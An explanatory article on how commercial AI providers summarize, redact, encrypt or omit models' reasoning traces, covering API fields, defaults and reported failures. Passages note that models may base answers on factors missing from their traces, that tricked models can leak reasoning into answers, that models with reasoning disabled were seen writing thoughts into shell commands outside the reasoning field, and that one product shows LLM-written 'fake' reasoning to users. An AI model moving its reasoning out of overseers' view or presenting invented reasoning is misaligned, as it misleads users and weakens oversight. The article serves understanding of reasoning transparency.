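# Summarized, redacted and encrypted reasoning in commercial AI models

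## What can a customer see of a model's reasoning?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell AI models that write out reasoning before they answer. All three companies charge for this text, but none lets customers of its commercial models read it in full. Customers instead get a summary, a blank where the text was redacted, or an encrypted copy. How much they lose depends on what the text is for and how well the substitute replaces it.

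### Reasoning models and their traces

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark, and the model picks each one based on the customer's request and what it has written so far. Older models went straight to the answer. A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, which researchers also call the raw chain of thought. In it, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes abandons the approach. It then writes the answer.

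Anthropic writes in *Thinking*, its guide for developers, that a model answering in a single pass has to be right the first time, without scratch work or revision. A reasoning trace removes that constraint because each intermediate result the model writes down becomes part of the text that the next tokens depend on. The model can then take as many steps as a long proof or a difficult bug needs.

OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, the units of text in a trace, depending on the problem. Even trivial requests produce some. In OpenAI's 2025 tutorial *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a developer asks the small reasoning model o4-mini for a joke, and 128 of the 148 tokens it generates are reasoning. In a sample in Google Cloud's *Thinking*, Google's Gemini uses 886 reasoning tokens on the simple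 quadratic equation x² + 4x + 4 = 0.

People use these models through a chat product or an API (application programming interface). In a chat product such as ChatGPT, the company that runs the website or app decides what appears on the screen. With an API, a developer's program sends a request and receives labelled fields of data, which it can display, store or ignore. Many products are built on an API, so the customer may be a developer whose own users see only what the developer passes on.

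How much of a model's reasoning a customer sees can depend on how they use the model. In Agent Studio, Google's web console for trying out models, a panel with a summary of the reasoning is on by default. A program that calls the same model through the API gets the summary only if the developer turns on a setting named `include_thoughts`. Google Cloud's documentation first describes Agent Studio as a way to inspect the full thinking process, but later describes the contents of the same panel as summarized steps. Only the second description fits the rest of Google's documentation.

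### Five forms of display

Across the industry, a customer who looks for the reasoning behind an answer may find any of the following.

- The raw trace: the full text, as the model wrote it.
- A reasoning summary: a shorter text made from the trace, usually by a separate model called the summarizer.
- An empty field: a reasoning block whose space for text is blank, which is known as omitted thinking.
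- A redacted block: reasoning that Anthropic withholds on safety grounds and returns only as encrypted data.
- An encrypted copy: the trace as a string of characters that the customer can store and send back but cannot read.

The encrypted copy of the reasoning usually comes with a summary or an empty field, while a redacted block contains only the encrypted copy. Customers can't read this copy, but it is useful because the model often has to resume its reasoning after an interruption. When a model needs a weather report to finish its answer, for example, it stops while the customer's program fetches the report, and should then continue reasoning from where it left off. In a stateless call, where the provider keeps no record of the conversation, the customer has to send the encrypted copy back. OpenAI's tutorial reports a gain of about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems, when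 developers returned the reasoning in this way.

An empty reasoning field can have several causes. With Anthropic's models, it results from a display setting that leaves out the reasoning text, mainly so that the answer starts to arrive sooner, at the same price. The customer can change this setting but has no such control over a redacted block. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists further reasons why a step of reasoning may come without a summary: the model did too little reasoning to summarize, the developer turned summaries off, or the reasoning took the form of images. Current models also sometimes skip reasoning for an easy request. To find out whether the model reasoned, a developer should check the count of reasoning tokens in the response rather than rely on an empty field.

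### One response, field by field

In a sample request from Anthropic's guide, a developer asks Claude Opus 5.5 for the largest whole number that divides both 1071 and 462. The request also sets the `display` option to "summarized", because this model would otherwise return no readable reasoning.

The response begins with metadata, including an identifier and the model's name. A list called `content` follows, containing two blocks.

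The first block has the `type` "thinking". Its `thinking` field holds the summary, which sets out the Euclidean algorithm: divide the larger number by the smaller, then repeat with the smaller number and the remainder until nothing is left over. So 1071 is 2 × 462 with 147 left over, 462 is 3 × 147 with 21 left over, and 147 is 7 × 21. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. The summary looks like complete working, and nothing in the field marks it as a summary. Developers learn that it is one from the documentation, where Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought.

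The same block has a `signature` field, which holds an encrypted copy of the full trace as a string beginning "EqQBCgIYAhIM". Anthropic's servers use it to confirm that Claude generated the block and to reconstruct the original reasoning when the customer sends the block back. If the developer had left `display` at its default, the `thinking` field would have been empty, but the block would still have included the signature.

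The second block has the `type` "text", and its `text` field gives the answer, 21. This is the only part an ordinary user of the developer's product is certain to need. The `stop_reason` field at the end has the value "end_turn", which means the model finished its answer rather than reaching a length limit. Anthropic bills the customer for every token of the original trace, and warns that the billed output token count will therefore not match the visible text.

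### Why a trace can be unsafe to show

A reasoning trace can contain dangerous information even when the answer is harmless. For example, a model asked how to make a nerve agent may work through the chemistry in its trace before refusing, and anyone who can read the trace then has the chemistry. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide for developers who run the company's downloadable gpt-oss models themselves, warns that raw traces may contain harmful content and may reveal the developer's private instructions to the model. It advises developers to show end users a summary instead of the trace, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT and its own API, where a summarizer reviews the material and blocks harmful content. OpenAI gives no figure for how often traces contain such content, so its warning is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

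A summarizer that has to block harmful content will sometimes omit parts of the reasoning trace, so some difference between the summary and the trace is by design.

### Two gaps between the summary and the model

A customer who reads a summary to learn how a model reached its answer relies on two kinds of faithfulness, either of which can fail without the other. Summary faithfulness is how accurately the summary reports the trace, and trace faithfulness is how accurately the trace reports what led the model to its answer.

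In the earlier divisor problem, nothing in the response would let the customer rule out two hypothetical failures. First, the summary might not match the trace. Claude's trace could have split both numbers into prime factors (3 × 3 × 7 × 17 and 2 × 3 × 7 × 11) and multiplied the shared 3 and 7 to get 21, while the summarizer described the Euclidean algorithm. The answer would be right and the summary would read well, but it would describe the trace falsely. Second, the summary might match the trace line for line, but the trace might not show how the model reached its answer. If the model had met this pair of numbers in training and would have answered 21 whatever it wrote beforehand, the trace would set out a sound method that played no part in the answer.

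Anthropic uses a different model from the one the customer is paying for to write its summaries, so they may not be faithful to the reasoning. The reasoning model never receives the summary, so an error in it doesn't affect the answer, and a correct answer is no evidence that the summary is accurate. In a sample from OpenAI's guide, a model asked for the capital of France replies in one plain sentence, but the accompanying summary discusses the city's history, art and culture and whether to add a hint of charm. The model may have considered these ideas and dropped them, or the summarizer may have added them, and only OpenAI can see the trace to check.

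The doubt about whether a trace is faithful has a different origin. The model generates each token of the trace through a very large number of arithmetic operations, and nothing guarantees that the text describes the operations that determined the answer. Reading the trace more closely cannot resolve this. An investigator has to experiment, for instance by planting a hint in the request, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the trace mentions the hint. Publishing raw traces would therefore remove any question about summaries, but it would not show whether the traces are faithful.

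Google's advice to developers does not address either difficulty. It recommends studying the summaries of Gemini's reasoning to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion", and using that to steer it towards better results. This may be good enough for debugging, since a rough summary can still reveal that Gemini misread the question, and the developer can test the fix. The summaries would be much weaker evidence for a bank that wanted to show that its model had ignored an applicant's sex. The bank would need the summary to accurately reflect the trace and the trace to reflect the computation, and it cannot check either through the API.

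### What providers return by default

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and whoever runs it has every token it generates, including the reasoning trace. OpenAI recommends that developers who offer its open-weight gpt-oss models through an API follow the convention of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Under that convention, the API returns the raw trace with the answer unless the request excludes it.

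The table below shows the defaults for developers who call the API, as of autumn 2026. Google's row also applies to newer models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, which have the same settings according to *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of Google's guide.

| Provider | Readable reasoning by default | Encrypted copy by default | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | In stateless calls; otherwise the trace stays on OpenAI's servers | Summary |
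| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and all Claude 5 models | None (empty field) | Yes | Summary |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier | Summary, once the developer turns reasoning on | Yes | Nothing fuller |
| Google, Gemini API | None | Yes | Summary |
| Open-weight models, under the OpenRouter convention | Raw trace | Not needed | Trace left out |

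## How do OpenAI and Google present reasoning?

OpenAI and Google now present reasoning in nearly the same way, as summaries. OpenAI hid the trace of its first reasoning model and has since let customers see somewhat more, always as a summary. Google at first let people read Gemini's raw thoughts, then replaced them with summaries in May 2025. Both companies' APIs now return readable reasoning only if the developer asks for it.

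### OpenAI's display from o1 to o4-mini

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. ChatGPT users could watch a description of the model's steps while they waited. Simon Willison pointed out the same day, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, that this description was a summary and that the raw reasoning tokens stayed hidden. Developers using the API received the answer without even a summary. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning.

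A few outsiders had already watched the chain of thought live at briefings OpenAI held before the release. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, later recalled that this was usually the moment that convinced people. He wrote this in a post on February 6, 2025, announcing that ordinary users would now get something closer to that experience. The post appears in Mezha.Media's *OpenAI will now demonstrate the o3-mini reasoning process in more detail* (2025).

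On February 6, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to show more of the reasoning of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model it had released on January 31. ChatGPT had at first shown only a brief summary. The change was a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released R1, a rival model whose users could read its reasoning as it wrote. Free and paid users would get the fuller display with o3-mini, and paid users would also get it with the o3-mini-high variant, according to a company post on X reproduced in eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*. An OpenAI spokesperson promised users "more clarity and confidence in its responses", according to iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025).

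The new text was still a summary. "These aren't the raw CoTs [chains of thought] but it's a big step closer," Brown wrote. OpenAI told reporters that it had added a step in which the model reviews the raw trace, removes unsafe content and simplifies complex ideas. The same step lets people who use ChatGPT in other languages read a version of the reasoning in their own language. Some users objected, according to the full headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1*.

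OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on April 16, 2025, and by May developers could request summaries of their reasoning through the API. In OpenAI's tutorial for these models, a developer asks o3 for the main differences between photosynthesis and cellular respiration. The summary has a bold heading, "Analyzing biological processes", and a paragraph in the first person. The paragraph mentions a side-by-side comparison covering topics such as formulas, energy flow and organisms, but it states no biological facts and refers to photosynthesis and respiration only as "certain processes". A developer could learn from the summary that o3 planned a comparison, but not whether it had confused the two processes while reasoning.

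### How a developer requests a summary

Developers ask for a summary with the `summary` setting in OpenAI's Responses API, the interface that the company recommends for reasoning models. The setting takes one of three values:

- `concise` requests a short summary.
- `detailed` requests a longer one.
- `auto` requests the most detailed summary available for the model.

For most models, `auto` currently gives the same result as `detailed`, though OpenAI may add finer levels. Not every model supports every level. OpenAI's API reference lists `concise` as available for its computer-use preview models and all reasoning models after GPT-5. The company's guide uses o4-mini as its example of a model with detailed summaries, but OpenAI had scheduled that model for shutdown on October 23, 2026.

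OpenAI warns that developers may need to complete organization verification, a check on who is behind an account, before they can get reasoning summaries from its latest models. It says this is "to ensure safe deployment". An unverified developer can therefore pay for a model's reasoning and receive its answers without being able to read even a summary of the reasoning.

The newest models in this line are GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI presents Astra as its model for the hardest projects. With default settings, GPT-6.2 Astra returns a reasoning item, which has an identifier and an empty `summary` list, and a message containing the answer. In a stateless call, the reasoning item also contains the encrypted copy, which developers using earlier models had to request. Setting `summary` to `auto` should add one or more pieces of summary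 text to the list, but no setting returns the trace itself.

Developers can turn reasoning off in OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 models by setting the reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject any request that uses this setting, so developers can't avoid the hidden text that way.

OpenAI's published example shows the format of a reasoning summary, but it comes from an older model and can't be used to judge the quality of GPT-6.2's summaries. The current guide shows a request asking GPT-6.2 Astra for the capital of France, followed by the response about Paris and its charm. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the June 2026 edition of the same guide, has the same response, with the same identifier, under a request to GPT-5.5. OpenAI's identifiers begin with the time of creation in hexadecimal, as a comparison with the timestamp in the tutorial's joke example confirms. This one dates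 from July 15, 2025, about three weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.

GPT models can also tell the user directly what they are doing. OpenAI suggests that developers who want text on the screen quickly ask the model for a short preamble before it starts its deeper reasoning. During long tasks, the model can send further updates, which the API labels `commentary` to distinguish them from the `final_answer`. In OpenAI's example, the model announces that it will inspect the logs and then summarize the root cause. These updates look much like reasoning summaries to an end user, but the reasoning model writes them itself and chooses what to report, while a summarizer works from the trace.

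### When OpenAI's summaries came back empty

OpenAI's API can return an empty list instead of a reasoning summary even when a developer has met all of OpenAI's requirements. In July 2025, a developer reported in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that o3 returned no summary more than 90% of the time, although the request asked for a detailed one. Another developer estimated that summaries arrived about 25% of the time. OpenAI's replies confirm that the problem existed, but these figures are impressions from people who chose to post about it, so they are weak evidence of how often the average customer had it.

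One participant suggested that the model's reasoning before a tool call might be too short to be worth summarizing. But in the opening post's example, o3 used 512 reasoning tokens before a tool call and the summary was still empty. Google lists too little reasoning as one cause of empty summaries in its own system, but the cause here was different.

OpenAI first attributed the failures to what it called a model-side behavior issue. It had seen them more often in long conversations, especially when the model called tools before writing a final answer. It said it had rolled back the underlying change and that summaries should now appear as expected. Several developers replied that nothing had improved, and one saw the same behavior in GPT-5.

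Later in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI gave a different explanation, describing the omissions as "known and expected" under certain conditions, particularly when a request includes tools. GPT-5 models already had an improved system for producing summaries, and OpenAI planned to bring it to o3 and o3-pro. In the meantime, it recommended leaving the `tools` setting out of requests entirely. This was little help to the people in the thread, many of whom were building agents, which work by calling tools. When a developer reported the same fault in GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, OpenAI replied that occasional empty summaries were still expected.

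OpenAI said it had fixed this fault, but customers later had to accept it as a limitation. OpenAI's current guide doesn't mention it, so a developer reading only the guide would conclude that requesting a summary is enough to get one.

The second documented failure affected only the `concise` setting. In *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, a developer reported in spring 2026 that it had stopped working on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, while `auto` and `detailed` still worked. The developer had verified the account and tried requests without tools. Another forum member reproduced the fault and passed it on to OpenAI.

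The developer's test case asks GPT-5.2 to multiply 674 by 324 and count the letter h in the English spelling of the result. The model correctly gets 218,376, or two hundred eighteen thousand three hundred seventy-six, but counts four. The right number is five, because there is also an h in "eighteen". GPT-5.2 used 302 reasoning tokens, but the summary, which might have shown where the count went wrong, was empty. A second run, on April 1, used 253 reasoning tokens and produced the same wrong count and another empty summary.

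When a summary comes back empty, one developer in the o3 thread has another language model write a "fake" reasoning text to display. Users of that product may read a plausible account of the model's reasoning that has no connection to the trace. Another participant wanted the summaries because openness about sources and steps helps win the trust of users who are skeptical of AI. An end user of either product would have no way to tell whether the displayed reasoning was a real summary or an invented one.

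### Gemini's thoughts before and after May 2025

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Users of Google AI Studio, the company's web console for developers, could open a panel and read the model's raw thoughts. Developers used that text to see where the model had misinterpreted a prompt.

Google announced thought summaries for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on May 20, 2025, at I/O, its annual developer conference. The models would return them through the Gemini API and Vertex AI, Google's cloud AI platform. Google described a summary as the model's raw thoughts organized into a clear format, with headers, key details and information about actions such as tool use. It said it hoped the more structured format would make Gemini easier to understand and debug.

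The change helped developers who used the API, which now returned an account of the model's reasoning. It was a loss for people who had relied on the raw thoughts in AI Studio, because summaries replaced them. Google's announced reason explains why it added summaries, but not why it removed the raw text. A structured summary can be easier to read than thousands of tokens of raw reasoning, but Google could have offered both and let developers choose, so readability alone doesn't justify withholding the original.

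### Google's thought step

Google's newer Interactions API, which was still in beta in May 2026, returns a list of steps in chronological order, with reasoning in separate `thought` steps. These can appear between the user's message, tool calls and the model's final output. Each thought step has a required `signature`, Google's name for the encrypted copy of the reasoning, and an optional `summary`, which can hold text, images or both. Google includes the signature even when the model has barely reasoned.

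A developer turns summaries on by setting `thinking_summaries` to `auto`. A step may still arrive with only its signature, for example after a very simple request, and Google tells developers to always handle empty or missing summaries. OpenAI's guide has no such warning, although its customers have encountered the same situation. The signature shows that the model produced a thought even when the summary is empty.

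Google's older interface, `generateContent`, has no separate thought steps, and the signature can be attached to any part of a response, including a tool call. A program written for one interface may therefore look for the reasoning in the wrong place when used with the other.

Google's streaming example uses a logic puzzle about which of three people lives in which house. In streaming, the server sends a response piece by piece as it becomes ready. Here it first opens a thought step, whose summary begins with the heading "Evaluating the clues". It then sends the signature and closes the step before starting the answer. The final usage record lists 62 input tokens, 171 output tokens and 297 thought tokens.

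In the stream printed in Google's example, the opening words of both the summary and the answer arrive in the event that starts each step, but the sample program above it reads only the later events that add text. If the server behaved exactly as the example shows, a developer who copied the program would lose the beginning of both texts.

### How the two displays compare

OpenAI and Google differ most clearly in how they describe what writes the summary. OpenAI refers to summarizers as separate components that vary from model to model. Google mentions no separate summarizer in its guide. It writes that thinking models "generate full thoughts" and then "output summaries", which leaves open whether Gemini summarizes its own reasoning or another model does. This matters when judging a summary, because a second model can misread a trace it didn't write, while a model that describes its own reasoning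 may have been trained to make that description look good.

Both companies stream summaries. In OpenAI's API, events announce each new part of the summary, deliver its text in fragments and mark its end. A slower summarizer can delay the stream. The developer who had to switch from `concise` to `detailed` in 2026 found that responses took one to two seconds longer, which users notice while waiting for the first words to appear.

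It is less certain whether the reasoning model ever reads its own summary. Anthropic explicitly rules this out for Claude, but OpenAI and Google don't in their guides. The way both systems work suggests that the models don't need the summary. After a tool call, OpenAI's models resume from the trace itself, stored or encrypted. In the tutorial's weather example, the reasoning carries over even though the summary list is empty. Google likewise relies on the signature, which every thought step has, with or without a summary. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI's models by default also reread available reasoning from earlier turns of the conversation, so the model works from its full earlier reasoning while the customer has at most a summary of it.

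| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the summary | A summarizer that varies by model | Not specified |
| Returned by default in the API | No | No |
| Settings | `auto`, `concise`, `detailed` | `auto`, `none` |
| Streaming | Yes | Yes, with the signature last |
| What carries reasoning into the next call | Stored or encrypted reasoning tokens | Signature |
| Warning about empty summaries in the guide | No | Yes |

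### Grok

xAI, the maker of the Grok models, has treated its models differently according to their strength. When it launched Grok 3 in February 2025, its owner, Elon Musk, said that the Grok app obscured some of the model's thoughts to stop competitors from copying it. In the API, xAI returned the reasoning text of Grok 3 mini, the smaller version. It didn't return the text of Grok 4, the stronger model that followed in July 2025, and instead offered developers an encrypted copy. The result is a split within one company's range, with the readable trace on the model that rivals would have least reason to copy.

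### Models with readable traces

OpenAI similarly sells access to GPT-6 without the reasoning trace but publishes the open-weight gpt-oss models. Its Responses API includes an event type for raw reasoning text. In the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*, a developer asked what the event was for, since OpenAI doesn't release raw tokens, and learned that it serves gpt-oss. A participant in the o3 thread said they had never received one of these events from OpenAI's own models.

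DeepSeek became known for readable reasoning after it released R1 as an open-weight model in January 2025 and showed the model's full reasoning in its chat app. According to OpenRouter, most of the models and providers it connects to return reasoning tokens, though OpenAI's o-series does not. That count may include summaries, because OpenRouter puts any readable reasoning it receives into the same `reasoning` field. Text there from a DeepSeek model may be the trace itself, while text from Claude or Gemini is at most a summary.

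The open-weight gpt-oss models write their reasoning and answer in one stream of text and mark which part is which, using a format OpenAI calls harmony. The software that runs the model reads the marks and sorts the text into separate fields. A company that hides the reasoning does so at this point, by choosing which fields to pass on. Developers still have to keep the reasoning when the model calls a tool partway through it, because the model needs that text to continue well. OpenAI also intends the reasoning to be used for analysis and safety research by the people who run the model.

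The model learns this format in training and can get it wrong. Armin Ronacher, a software developer who wrote about the subject in August 2026, calls the placement of reasoning tokens a learned convention. If someone tricks a model into treating its reasoning as part of the answer, some of that reasoning may leak into the visible text. One common way to switch reasoning off also relies on this convention. The software begins the model's turn with the marker that closes the reasoning section, so the model continues as though it had finished reasoning. This doesn't always work. Ronacher has seen older models with reasoning disabled write their thoughts into shell commands and send them to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives. Their reasoning then appeared in the log of tool calls rather than in the reasoning field.

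## How does Anthropic redact, summarize and omit Claude's thinking?

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, showed customers nearly all of its reasoning, omitting only flagged passages. The Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, came with a summarizer. Starting with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, new models return an empty reasoning field unless developers ask for a summary. Anthropic applied each change only to new models, so what customers can read depends on which Claude model they use.

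### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's visible trace

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, with an "extended thinking" mode that users could turn on for harder questions. At launch, paid subscribers and API customers could read the reasoning "in raw form". *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) gives three reasons for showing it. People could check Claude's answers more easily and might get better ones. Anthropic's safety researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. The reasoning was also interesting to read, and some Anthropic researchers with backgrounds in math and physics found it eerily similar to how they work through hard problems.

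Anthropic warned that Claude's reasoning might disappoint some readers. It hadn't given the reasoning the character training that shapes Claude's answers, because it wanted the model to be free to think whatever led to a solution. The reasoning could therefore sound detached and contain wrong or half-formed ideas. The company also said that models very often base decisions on factors that don't appear in their reasoning.

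Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and said it would reconsider whether to show reasoning in later releases, since its security concerns would be more serious with more capable models. In a footnote, it suggested as a possible compromise that a model could keep its reasoning private by default but always answer truthfully when asked about it, perhaps with the ability to refuse some requests.

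### Redacted thinking blocks

Even in the preview, Anthropic withheld some passages of Claude's thinking. It named child safety, cyber attacks and dangerous weapons as topics where the thinking might contain harmful content. Claude could still write about them while reasoning, because this might help it produce a benign answer. Anthropic encrypted the relevant part before it reached the user, who saw the message "the rest of the thought process is not available for this response".

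In its documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic told API customers that its safety systems occasionally flag Claude's reasoning and that it then encrypts "some or all" of the thinking block. The API returns the encrypted part as a separate block of type `redacted_thinking`, with a long string of characters in its `data` field. In the sample response, a readable thinking block comes first, then a redacted block, then the answer. When a response streams, ordinary reasoning arrives in small pieces, but a redacted block arrives in a single event. As with the signature, Anthropic's servers decrypt the block when the customer sends it back.

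Developers could hide the redacted blocks and show the rest of the reasoning, but Anthropic asked them to tell users that some of it might be encrypted. It suggested the sentence "Some of Claude's internal reasoning has been automatically encrypted for safety reasons", followed by an assurance that this didn't affect the quality of the responses.

The assurance about quality is plausible, since Claude works from its full reasoning whether or not the user can read it, but the assurance covers only the answer. A user who opens the reasoning to check a calculation may find that the step they needed is redacted. The block also doesn't include a reason for the redaction, so the user can't tell whether Claude reasoned about a dangerous subject or the safety system wrongly flagged a harmless one.

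Anthropic said it wanted redaction to be rare and limited to cases where the potential for harm was high. It didn't give a rate or explain how the safety system decides what to flag. Anthropic also published a string of characters that made the API return a redacted block whenever a prompt contained it, so that developers could test how their software handled these blocks.

The block type still exists, and Anthropic's current guide says the API might return one when it has redacted portions of Claude's reasoning for safety. A program that uses tools has to send redacted blocks back along with ordinary ones, and a program that keeps only blocks of type `thinking` will silently drop them and break the exchange. Anthropic's documentation from autumn 2025 still had the suggested sentence for users, the advice to be transparent and the test string. The current passage on redacted blocks has none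 of these, so developers who start there don't learn what to tell users about redaction.

It's less clear which models still produce redacted blocks. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells access to Claude through its Bedrock service, associates them with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the Claude 4 models, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the service encrypts the full reasoning and returns it in the `signature` field. There is less need for a separate redacted block when customers can't see the full reasoning, although a summary could still repeat a dangerous detail. Anthropic's current guide doesn't limit the blocks to particular models, so developers should be ready to receive one from any Claude model.

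### Summaries in Claude 4

Anthropic introduced the summarizer with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report on the two models, an additional, smaller model summarized "lengthier thought processes". Only around 5% of traces were long enough to need this, and users saw the rest in full. Developers could opt in to a Developer Mode to see every trace without summarization.

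The 5% figure comes from Anthropic's own experience, and the company doesn't say how long a trace had to be to get summarized. It is also a share of traces, not of text. If 95 of every 100 traces ran to 500 tokens and the other five ran to 20,000, those five would contain about two thirds of all the reasoning, and customers would get only a summary of them. Long traces also tend to come from hard problems, where a reader has the most reason to look at the working.

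Anthropic gave developers a simpler account in its documentation from autumn 2025. It said that the API returned a summary of the full reasoning for Claude 4 models, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 continued to return the full text. It didn't mention a minimum length, but it did say that the first few lines were more detailed than the rest, which helped developers refine their prompts. The most likely way to reconcile the two accounts is that the summarizer condensed only what came after a certain point in each trace, so a short trace would have been returned in full.

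Access to the full text became harder to find. Anthropic offered it through Developer Mode in May 2025, but by that autumn it was telling customers to contact its sales team in the "rare cases" where they needed the complete output. Bedrock customers had to ask their account team, according to AWS's *Extended thinking*. Anthropic's current guide doesn't mention this option in its description of summaries. Some customers may still have private arrangements, but an ordinary developer can't get the full text by changing a request.

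AWS warns that the prompt given to the summarizer may change, and Anthropic has said that summarization in general may change. This limits what a developer can learn by comparing summaries over time. If Claude's summaries grow shorter or stop mentioning doubts, Claude may be reasoning differently, or the summarizer may have new instructions. The developer can't tell which from Claude's answers, because the reasoning model never receives the summary.

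Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models still show the detailed opening lines, but that Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model from the spring of 2026, summarizes from the first token. The text shown for that model therefore probably contains none of Claude's original reasoning.

### The empty field

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026), it changed the default for Claude's thinking from a summary to an empty field. Every model Anthropic has released since then has the same default.

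The change affected existing programs that asked the model to reason without setting the display option. Opus 4.6 returned a summary, while the same request to Opus 4.7 returned a thinking block with no text and gave no error message. An application that showed the summary to its users would have shown them a blank space. A company that kept the summaries as a record would have stored empty strings, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning that it couldn't read.

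Other software also had to adapt. On the day of the release, Willison (2026) added a `thinking_display` option in *llm-anthropic 0.25*, an update to the plug-in that connects his command-line tool to Claude. The summarized text was available only in the tool's JSON output or logs, so someone reading ordinary answers in a terminal still wouldn't have seen it.

Developers now choose among three values for the `display` setting. The newest, `updates`, applies to short notes that some Claude models write between tool calls.

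| `display` value | Reasoning | Notes between tool calls | Default on |
|---|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | Summary | Summary | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| `omitted` | Empty field | Empty field | Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| `updates` (in beta) | Empty field | Summary | No model |

The default matters more on models that reason without being told to. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 don't reason until the developer turns reasoning on, so a developer needs one setting to start it and another to read about it. The Claude 5 models reason by default. Developers can turn this off on Sonnet 5, and on Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 except at the two highest effort levels. They can't turn it off on the Fable and Mythos models or Opus 5.5. A request to Opus 5.5 with default settings can therefore produce reasoning that the developer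 pays for but doesn't see.

When Claude decides that a request is simple enough to answer directly, the API returns no thinking block, whatever the display setting. A thinking block with an empty field therefore means that Claude wrote something there. The empty field doesn't show how much Claude wrote, and on the newer models the hidden text may be a note to the user rather than reasoning.

A developer who has read the guide can restore the summary with one line of code. The default affects people who use Claude through someone else's product more, because they can't change the request. They see the summary only if the developer knows about the setting, accepts a slower start to each answer and builds a place to display the text.

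### Progress updates between tool calls

Claude can spend a long time on a task, calling one tool after another, and a user who sees no output may wonder whether it's still working. On seven recent models (Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5), Claude can write a progress update before a tool call, telling the user what it has just found and what it's about to do.

Anthropic illustrates this with a login test that fails after an hour of uptime. The response contains three blocks:

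- The first is a thinking block with an empty field, which holds Claude's hidden reasoning.
- The second is also a thinking block, but its text tells the user that the program's retry code never refreshes an expired token, and that Claude will edit the file `auth.py` to add the missing step.
- The third is the call to the editing tool, with the name of the file.

With `display` set to `updates`, the only thinking blocks that contain text are progress updates, which Claude writes for the user, so a developer can show those blocks as status lines and ignore the rest. With `summarized`, thinking blocks can also contain summaries of Claude's reasoning, and the developer can't tell these apart from the progress updates.

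A second model summarizes Claude's note, normally in a sentence or two, even when Claude wrote the note for display. The user sees the summary, but Anthropic gives Claude the full note when the developer sends the block back. OpenAI's commentary messages serve a similar purpose, but OpenAI doesn't describe using a summarizer for them.

Claude writes at most one update before each tool call and can skip any of them. It writes fewer in long chains of tool calls and at higher effort levels, when users may be waiting longest. If a response stops early because it reaches a length limit, the last block may contain a fixed sentence about the interruption instead of an update. Anthropic also tells developers to expect a pause of several seconds before an update appears.

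Sonnet 5.5's lowest thinking setting, `between_tools`, turns off the reasoning that normally comes before the first action, but the updates still arrive as readable text. Anthropic accepts this setting only at high effort or below.

Updates help users supervise Claude, but users can draw only modest conclusions from them. In the login example, the user learns what Claude believes is wrong and can compare that with the edit, because the tool call is visible. The user can't see the evidence that led Claude to blame the retry code, or any other explanation it considered, because the thinking block above is empty. If the diagnosis were mistaken, a confident update would look much the same.

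### Requests for the reasoning in the answer

A customer who can't read the reasoning field might ask Claude to write its reasoning into the answer instead. Anthropic has blocked much of this workaround. Several recent Claude models have safety classifiers, which are separate checks that can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists `reasoning_extraction` as one of the categories, covering requests for the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response text. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 might refuse such requests.

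The API returns the refusal as a normal response instead of an error. Its `stop_reason` field is "refusal", and another field gives the category. A program that checks only for errors could mistake the result for an empty answer.

Many of the prompts that cause these refusals look harmless. Anthropic's examples include a scratchpad for the model to fill in before it answers, a request for its private notes or a running log of its reasoning, and a field named `reasoning`, `thinking` or `trace` in structured output. An insurer that asks Claude to sort claims and return a `decision` and a `reasoning` for each one could trigger the classifier, even with no interest in copying the model. The wording may also be hard to find, since it can be in a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or in a tool's description.

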